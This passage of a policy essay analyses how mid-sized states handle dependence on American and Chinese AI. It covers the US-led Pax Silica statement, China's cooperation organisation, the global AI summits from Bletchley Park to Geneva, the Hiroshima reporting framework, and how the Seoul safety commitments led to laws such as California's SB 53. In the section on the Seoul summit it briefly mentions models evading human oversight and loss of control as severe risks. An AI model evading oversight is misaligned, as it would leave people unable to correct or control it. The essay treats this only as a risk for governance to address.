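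At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI policy, which Japan's foreign ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and more private investment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is stronger than the text, in which signatories only "aim", "seek" or "intend" to do things. A signatory could still pass a demanding law on frontier models, but American diplomats could then quote the statement against it.

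The State Department may want more than the texts require. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter to the statement's signatories. According to Brookings, the draft says that joining Pax Silica is a commitment and is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China, so the wording could also apply to a joint project among American allies. The letter is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it, so it shows what officials were considering but not settled policy.

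### China's offer

The draft letter is most likely aimed at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. According to MLex (2026), it is open to all countries and aims to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor ones. The chair's statement from that month's Shanghai conference backed the new organisation and called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations.

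Those are requests to all countries, and China has said much more about the benefits of membership than about the duties. For now, members seem to commit to little more than political support for a body that China leads. The greater risk might be to their relations with Washington. Kazakhstan has signed up to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, so it would be among the first to have to choose between them if the United States enforced the draft letter.

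Chinese companies offer something more practical: open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. According to Brookings, Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier are available at very low cost. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy running in a Kenyan or Brazilian data centre, so these models are useful insurance against an American cut-off. But users still depend on China for newer versions and need chips to run the models. Security agencies may also refuse to allow Chinese systems in power grids or hospitals, whatever their price.

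### Pressure over digital rules

The June directive showed that the United States can cut allies off, but it was a response to a security report. Cases where Washington objected to another government's rules are more useful for judging whether dependence deters legislation.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and said it placed an unfair burden on American technology companies, according to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration*. He also warned governments against partnering with authoritarian states on AI. A few months later, Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their* (2025) described Washington and large American companies as trying to make other countries choose between American and Chinese technology.

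Canada faced more direct pressure. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3 percent tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies. Two days later Canada said it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada was unusually exposed because more than 70 percent of its exports go to the United States.

The evidence that American pressure deters AI legislation is indirect, because neither case involved a law on frontier models and a tax is easier to give up in negotiations than a safety rule. Deterrence is also hard to observe, since a minister who fears retaliation may never introduce a bill. Still, after the Canadian case, a government with similar trade ties could reasonably expect a response if it imposed burdensome requirements on American developers.

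### Specialising, aligning, pooling and hedging

Many governments have responded to dependence with "sovereign AI" strategies, which aim to give a country more control over the AI it uses. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compares computing power to the grain and fuel that Finland stores for emergencies. She wants to ensure that nobody can switch off a critical part of Europe's AI supply, even if Europe does not own every part. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that the real choice for many governments is how to manage their dependence.

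Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies. One is to specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have done with chip-making. This takes a long time and involves guessing which parts will matter in ten years. A government can also lose a specialised company to a foreign buyer. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss for Britain.

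Aligning with one power is quicker. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and used its capital and energy to obtain investment and access to advanced models. But an aligned state relies on its patron staying friendly, and Chatham House warns that the state may have to accept the patron's standards and regulations. This strategy probably leaves a state the least freedom to legislate of the four.

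Pooling means several states buy computing power, fund research or set rules together. It is the most promising strategy for a state that wants to regulate, because retaliation against one member becomes retaliation against all, and companies have more to lose by leaving a common market. It is also slow and expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI alone would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money for large AI data centres, while member states were still competing to host them.

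A state can also hedge by using suppliers from several countries and building its own capacity where a cut-off would hurt most. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but also pays for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging takes skilled staff and careful contracts. Without them, a government can come to rely on one supplier without having decided to. Hedging can also make every supplier's government suspicious.

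Hedging between the United States and China is easier for some of Tran's "technological swing states" than for others. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, while its army and factories rely on the United States. Its chip plants cost billions and can't be moved, so it has tried to put off choosing a side. Even so, its export-control waivers depended on American officials, who signalled in mid-2025 that they might revoke them. Singapore's strengths are in data services, cybersecurity and technical standards, which it can adapt to new partners at much lower cost.

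None of these strategies removes dependence altogether. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

### Leverage and its limits

Some mid-sized states supply things that American developers can't easily replace. The Netherlands' ASML has no competitor in the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Nvidia is a client of Taiwan's TSMC. South Korea produces more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, according to one projection that Tran cites. The Gulf states have energy for data centres. Carney has proposed that Canada, Britain and other European countries join Japan and South Korea to share computing power and use their companies' place in the supply chain as leverage.

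These states have seldom used this leverage against Washington, partly because the United States could retaliate. Brookings lists several possible measures, including licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, so the Dutch government doesn't fully control its strongest asset. Taiwan has even less room to threaten the United States, given the danger of conflict with China.

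Timing is another problem. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the directive. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, the company would lose sales immediately, but American developers could keep using the chips they already had. The main effect would be on the chips available in later years.

Brookings advises against using these assets to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that mid-sized states want to avoid, and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint. This advice seems right for a state acting alone. Carney's coalition could make a more credible threat, but only if Japan and South Korea were willing to risk their security ties with Washington, and both have joined Pax Silica.

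Mid-sized states have done better by offering what they have than by threatening to withhold it. The Emirates, for example, got their data centres by supplying energy and capital. Chatham House recommends that other states trade their specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Such a guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the company, because a contract with Anthropic alone would not have kept Fable 5 running for foreign users on 12 June.

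## Convening: what the host of a summit controls

Hosting a summit costs far less than building a data centre, and it is much less likely to provoke retaliation than withholding chip-making machines. Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and its government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs organising it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). As host, it can choose the theme, invite the guests and write the first draft of anything they sign.

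Convening a summit usually includes agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems people discuss and in what terms. But a government can also set the agenda at a summit hosted by another country. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) credited Vice President Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" at the summit France hosted in Paris. A mediator, by contrast, helps the parties to an existing dispute settle it, and has less say over the subject than a convener does.

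Geneva also shows the difference between convening a meeting and providing the venue. Switzerland sets the terms of its own summit there, but not those of the UN's Global Dialogue, held in the same city in July 2026. At the Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti was one speaker among participants from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he used his speech to announce the dates of the Swiss summit.

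### What the host decides

The invitation list may be the host's strongest power, because a government that isn't in the room can't object to the text. Britain used two lists at Bletchley Park. China joined the first day's talks and the general declaration. On the second day, ten states, the EU and ten companies, but not China, agreed to work together on testing new models for national security and other risks, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Six months later, the same ten states and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, as listed in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024).

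Hosts also choose the title and theme. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". At a safety summit, a delegate can bring up loss of control over AI without explaining why it belongs there. India divided its summit into seven "chakras", or pillars, only one of which was about trustworthy AI. Swiss officials told ThePrint they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality.

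The first draft matters because most delegations will try to change only the parts they can't accept. EU governments received a revised draft of India's text on 10 February 2026, eight days before the dates on the declaration. That draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version apart from a blank for the number of countries, so ministers had little left to decide in New Delhi except whether to sign.

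A host can decide which companies to admit and what to ask of them. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their safety policies five days before the Bletchley summit opened, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some might have done so anyway, but a summit gives companies a deadline and an audience. In New Delhi, India included its own companies alongside global developers as signatories of voluntary commitments.

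Side announcements don't need the other participants' consent, so they can be more specific than a declaration. Britain used Bletchley to present its new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models. But guests can use the summit for their own announcements too. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced a set of programmes to finance and support exports of American AI, and India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines.

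The choice of the next host affects what happens to unresolved proposals. Some participants at Bletchley wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should test models early in training. Britain recorded these ideas in its summary and left them for the summits in South Korea and France, but it had no way to make either country take them up.

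### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The Netherlands and South Korea had already held a summit on military AI in February 2023, but the main series began that November at Bletchley Park. Britain wanted governments to agree that frontier AI was dangerous enough to need joint action, and four of its five published objectives were about frontier safety. Britain invited about 150 people. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, and no country present refused to join. The participants resolved to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but accepted no specific duties. The British institute and a scientific report on AI risks are the two things from Bletchley that have lasted. Britain commissioned the report from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who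 presented a new edition in New Delhi more than two years later.

South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain in May 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for governing AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024), so safety already shared the agenda with other goals. In addition to the leaders' declaration, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the talks but didn't sign, The Independent reported. The ministers agreed to work out when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, for instance by helping someone obtain chemical weapons or by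 evading human oversight. At least 25 of the 27 countries later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no such thresholds. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul, and these have lasted longer than the ministers' plan.

France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025. The previous October, Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) had noted that France was playing down safety in favour of economic growth. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed a non-binding statement of broad principles for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A more durable result was the reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the OECD rolled out in Paris. The OECD was already working on a second version a year later, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). But the system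 came from the G7, and France mainly provided an occasion to launch it.

India wanted its February 2026 summit to spread access to AI and show off its own industry. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, though other counts range from 86 countries to 91 countries and organisations. The list includes the United States, China, Britain, and both Russia and Ukraine. India delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures, according to *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a collection of successful uses of AI, and this wording commits them to nothing. Leading developers separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented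 languages. Ten months later, it is too early to know how much of this will last.

Switzerland has no declaration yet, so only its aims can be judged. The Swiss Federal Council said in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that hosting would let the country help shape the debate, draw attention to international law and strengthen its position in research. The summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity and responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help decide its direction and recruit participants. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also describes a series of events before the summit that are open to companies, researchers and campaigners, which gives outsiders some chance to influence the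 agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo, so whatever Switzerland starts will soon depend on a government with quite different interests.

### Refusing in Paris, signing in New Delhi

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. According to Nawar's opinion article *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, both said that it lacked "operational clarity" and did not deal adequately with national security. These can't be the only reasons, because a year later both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no operational detail and only a vague passage on security.

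Nawar's own explanation of the American decisions is more convincing. Unlike the New Delhi statement, the Paris one seemed to open the way to international limits on American policy. India's text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and promises respect for national sovereignty. Washington could sign it without changing the position Kratsios stated at the same summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings thinks the signature may mean the administration is open to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the news agency AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

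The topics probably mattered too. France had put inclusion and sustainability in the title of its statement. In New Delhi, Kratsios named climate and equity as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". India's declaration does not use the words "inclusive", "sustainable" or "climate", but it keeps part of the substance in more acceptable language, such as affordable access to AI and energy-efficient systems.

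Britain's change of position is harder to explain, because its stated objections to the Paris text apply equally to the New Delhi one. It may have wanted to avoid splitting from Washington both times, but the only evidence here is that the two governments made the same choice about signing at each summit.

China had less to reconsider, since it had already endorsed the Bletchley and Paris texts. The New Delhi declaration places no requirements on Chinese companies, and its promises of affordable AI for developing countries are close to what China offers them. The Seoul ministerial statement, which China didn't sign, was much more specific about dangerous capabilities. China also seems to have put little effort into the New Delhi summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who said that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese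 New Year.

India's draft of 10 February was already as mild as the final text, so any concessions to Washington or Beijing must have come earlier, or India may have written a mild text from the start. The language on risk had changed considerably since the Bletchley declaration a little over two years before.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
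| Further study | Understanding "potential risks" is "especially urgent" | Understanding "potential security aspects" "remains important" |
| Developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Governments | Risk-based policies and better public capacity for testing | "Appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |

The second row is the most telling because both declarations include the phrase "deepening our understanding", and the later one omits only the urgency. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

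American pressure explains only part of this shift. South Korea had broadened the agenda in 2024, and Csernatoni described France's turn away from safety a month before Trump was elected. A text for 87 countries was also likely to be weaker than one for 28, as Downs and Barrett would expect. Kratsios gives Vance too much credit, since the hosts had begun the shift themselves.

### Investment, status and safety

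The figures from New Delhi suggest that India's main interest was investment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spend evenly, they will invest only about $54 billion in the first two years. Either most of the minister's total must come from others, or it includes money that companies will spend much later.

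Some of the announced investment was not new, either. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across developing countries by 2030, and it had already committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. A summit is a good time for companies to announce plans they have already made, so its effect on investment is almost certainly smaller than the headlines suggest.

The EU promoted its InvestAI initiative at the Paris summit, with a target of mobilising €200 billion. Although the money was not French, a host that wants its own AI industry to grow has good reason to welcome such an announcement. Nawar notes that the summit also included calls to cut bureaucracy so that Europe would not fall behind the United States and China. France therefore hosted both a discussion of AI's dangers and a campaign for faster development.

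The pledges in New Delhi specified companies, amounts and dates, while the declaration's passage on security specified none of these. This is partly because a company can announce a data centre on its own, but a declaration needs the agreement of dozens of governments. The summit's format is better evidence of the host's choices, because the host controls it. India opened its summit to 300,000 people by Brookings' count, or more than 500,000 according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). An Indian official called this a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers. Brookings called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and TIME compared both the Paris and New Delhi summits to trade fairs.

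Britain has the best claim to have put safety first. It kept the meeting small and focused on frontier models. The funding in its summary was £80 million for a programme with several partners on responsible AI, mainly in Africa, which is far less than the later pledges. But Britain also wanted status, and its government called the summit the "first of its kind" and its institute the "world's first". Switzerland says openly that it wants to strengthen its reputation for research.

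A summit held for these motives can still be useful for safety. Investors and heads of government give company leaders a reason to attend, and safety researchers can then reach them in person. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Nolan that people in New Delhi discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". India got the investment announcements it wanted, but the discussions of these risks took place in the corridors and none of it reached the official outcome.

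### Spectacle or influence

Csernatoni calls much of this "AI summit pageantry". In her view, the meetings take up a great deal of attention, while leaders sign symbolic declarations and leave companies free to choose which voluntary rules to follow. The display can obscure the lack of enforceable rules. Hosts also compete to hold events, which adds to the confusion of overlapping initiatives. But she doesn't want governments to abandon summits. She thinks summits are well placed to bring the right people together and should lead to binding agreements on the most dangerous technologies.

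In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht is more pessimistic about binding agreements and more hopeful about the meetings themselves. Leicht expects the United States and China to govern the underlying technology and fight off outside attempts to control it, and thinks AI has become too important to ordinary politics to be confined to a special forum. But a summit can help other governments understand what is coming and make narrow deals on trade, access and industrial policy. By this standard New Delhi did reasonably well, since India came away with investment pledges and a place in Pax Silica.

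The opposite argument is that convening is itself a form of power. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They found that all four forums prioritised the same ten themes, including education and the digital economy, but addressed them differently. They conclude that "governance power lies in convening the conversation rather than monopolising the technology". ASEAN, for example, works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. The paper describes the G20 as a place where rivals can at least agree on minimum standards.

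This is weak evidence about the AI summits. The four forums meet regularly and have permanent members, while the AI summits get a new host and often a new theme each time. APEC and the G20 also include both the United States and China, so agreement there doesn't show what other countries can achieve without them. Most importantly, shared themes in official documents show that governments talk about the same things, not that a host changed what any government or company did.

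The history of the summits supports Turobov and colleagues on one point, since successive hosts changed what governments discussed, and the vocabulary of the declarations changed too. Hosting gives a country power over the agenda that it would struggle to get in other ways without a frontier developer. But Csernatoni's complaint is about conduct. To answer it, a summit would have to lead governments or companies to do something burdensome or unwelcome that they would not otherwise have done.

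Bengio's report comes closest to passing this test, because Britain commissioned it at Bletchley and it has continued through three changes of host. It has given governments a common account of the evidence, though that alone doesn't make anyone act. The Seoul plan for risk thresholds looks much more like spectacle. Governments promised to work together on a difficult problem, but two summits later most of them signed a declaration that didn't mention it.

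The New Delhi company commitments offer a fairer test because they are recent and partly measurable. By June 2027, researchers could check whether signatories have published more data on how people use their models, and tested those models in more languages, than companies that did not sign. Companies may have signed because they already planned to do these things, so the clearest evidence of an effect would be a company that started only after the summit. If signatories have done no more than other companies, that would support the charge that the summit was a spectacle.

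The Geneva summit will show whether a host can restore a serious passage on frontier risks to the text and still get an American signature, which India either could not do or did not try to do. Switzerland has made safe use part of one of its two priorities, but the American government opposes a focus on safety at such meetings.

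## Norm-setting: how voluntary texts become expected conduct

A declaration that changes nothing in its first year can still matter later if governments and companies come to expect the conduct it describes. States that can't bind frontier developers by law depend heavily on such norm-setting. Mid-sized states promoted two voluntary texts that are now old enough to assess: the G7 code of conduct that Japan launched in 2023, and the safety commitments that Britain and South Korea obtained from companies in Seoul in 2024.

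### The norm life cycle

Much research on how norms spread starts from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). The two political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors. People attach a moral judgement to it, so anyone who breaks it can expect disapproval. A successful norm goes through three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second.

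In the first stage, a promoter persuades a few governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promoted the first Geneva Convention. Promoters need an organisation to work from. They usually also need states to write the norm into specific rules, because without them it is unclear what counts as a violation.

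A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France both produced landmines, so they probably added a lot to the ban when they backed it in 1997, whereas a country with no landmines adds little.

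After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because other states praise those that conform and criticise those that don't, and because leaders want to look legitimate and be well thought of. In the last stage the norm becomes a habit that hardly anyone debates, such as the rule that armies may not shoot medics.

Some of this history is encouraging for mid-sized states. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. But the critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China, and a norm also has to reach companies, which the theory mostly doesn't cover.

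The subject of an AI norm may also limit its spread. In the research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. Many of the campaigners who succeeded against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never reached a tipping point. A rule against models that produce sexual images of children fits the pattern of successful norms well. A rule that developers must prepare for loss of control over AI is harder to promote, because the worst harm is still hypothetical and its causes are complicated.

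The theory can't predict when a norm will reach a tipping point, as its authors acknowledge, and many norms never reach one. It is more useful for judging how far a norm has progressed.

### Ways to harden a voluntary text

A voluntary text can become expected conduct in at least five ways, and only one of them requires a parliament. The mildest is reporting. If companies regularly publish what they do to follow a code, customers and journalists can compare them, and a company that publishes nothing may have to explain why.

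Technical standards turn a principle into a procedure that an auditor can check. For example, auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their AI. Standards can also enter law indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

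Procurement lets a government impose conditions as a customer that it couldn't easily impose as a regulator. A health ministry could buy only AI tools built on models covered by a published safety framework. Any state with a budget can do this, although a small buyer has little bargaining power with a frontier developer. Insurers could also charge more to cover companies that ignore a well-known code, but they would need to price the risk, which is difficult for catastrophes that have never happened.

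The last route is statute, which turns voluntary conduct into a legal duty. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's view that the most realistic path to coordination is "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become market expectations that function like regulation. The Hiroshima code has moved towards becoming expected conduct mainly through reporting, while the Seoul commitments have reached statute.

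### The Hiroshima code and its reports

Japan began the Hiroshima Process during its G7 presidency in 2023, and by the end of the year the group had a code of conduct with 11 commitments for organisations developing advanced AI. Companies did not sign it individually, so at first outsiders had no good way to tell which ones were following it.

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). It launched the reporting framework in February 2025. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies in the first batch of answers that April, and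 the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports for the whole first round.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small companies, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has different questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to report under it.

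The OECD had published 35 reports in 2026 by 19 November, compared with 25 in all of 2025. Only about 20 of the organisations that had promised to report had a report published by then. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those without one, but they can still submit because there is no final deadline.

Most of the growth came from organisations that do not develop frontier AI. Ten of the 35 reports are from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, while none of the 2025 reports were. This suggests that a country holding the G7 presidency can recruit participants at home. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and a South Korean preparatory school has reported twice. The list includes no report from Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

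The OECD interpreted the first 20 reports it analysed as a sign of "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", but they can't really show that, because reporting was voluntary and the companies with the most to hide could stay away. The OECD also publishes answers without checking them and states that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

In terms of the life cycle, Japan found a permanent organisation to support its norm, and the process has survived several changes of presidency. Most of the summit texts have not progressed this far. The code still has no penalty for a poor answer to the questionnaire, and making the questionnaire easier for small companies does little to change how the largest developers behave.

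### From the Seoul pledges to statute

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments copied a practice that a few companies had already adopted. Anthropic published its first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, and according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul text drew on this policy and similar documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a document, now usually called a safety framework, sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

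Sixteen companies made the commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025), and promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit.

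Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the 12 were new since Seoul, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. Among companies from mid-sized states, South Korea's Naver, Canada's Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists France's Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute among six signatories that had not. The six also include all three Chinese signatories. IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

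California made the practice a legal duty with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework for its frontier models. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. In Europe, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the European Commission's AI Office a framework.

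The table below compares the Seoul text with the three American laws, drawing mainly on the comparison in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Text | Legal force | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None | None | Optional |
| California SB 53, 2025 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any |
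| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | In force from January 2027 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Mandatory audits from 2028 |

The laws are binding, unlike the pledge, but they cover fewer models. CSIS notes that outside estimates in May 2026 put only three models above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the models it released in 2026 also fall below the threshold. The Seoul commitments have no compute threshold, so they still apply to models that the California law doesn't cover.

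SB 53 is also weak on enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

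### Whether the pledges caused the laws

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols. SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. The law's findings state that major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication" of frameworks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time but said they would need regulation behind them.

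The dates make it doubtful, though, that these laws simply followed from Seoul. Wiener introduced an earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Seoul. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and be able to shut a model down completely. EU negotiators had also agreed on the AI Act's main duties for the most capable models in December 2023. And in SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the industry's own practice, which began before Seoul.

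CSIS prefers the term "coevolution", in which companies, legislators and researchers developed the pledges and the laws together. The same people often worked on both. Bengio supported SB 1047 and, after Newsom vetoed it, chaired the group that drafted the risk-mitigation part of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group working on the code and co-wrote the expert report on which California based SB 53.

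The Seoul summit may have made SB 53's requirement to publish frameworks easier to pass, though it probably didn't give legislators the idea. By the time the bill reached a vote, nine more companies had frameworks than before the summit, so supporters could present the requirement as something responsible developers already did. The amendments fit this explanation. To win over opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Most companies had not promised such audits, whereas the frameworks that the bill still required were something companies already published.

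A voluntary text may limit a later law as well as prepare for it. If Britain and South Korea had persuaded companies to promise audits in 2024, mandatory audits might have been easier to pass in California. The limit isn't absolute, though, because Illinois passed an audit requirement without such a promise.

Laws also influenced the voluntary texts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It still describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

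Britain and South Korea promoted the norm as hosts, and then legislators elsewhere, in jurisdictions with a large market or the developers' headquarters, made it binding. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

### How well companies keep their promises

The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), covers the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies from July 2023 onwards. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the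 indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

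These scores measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable. But for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

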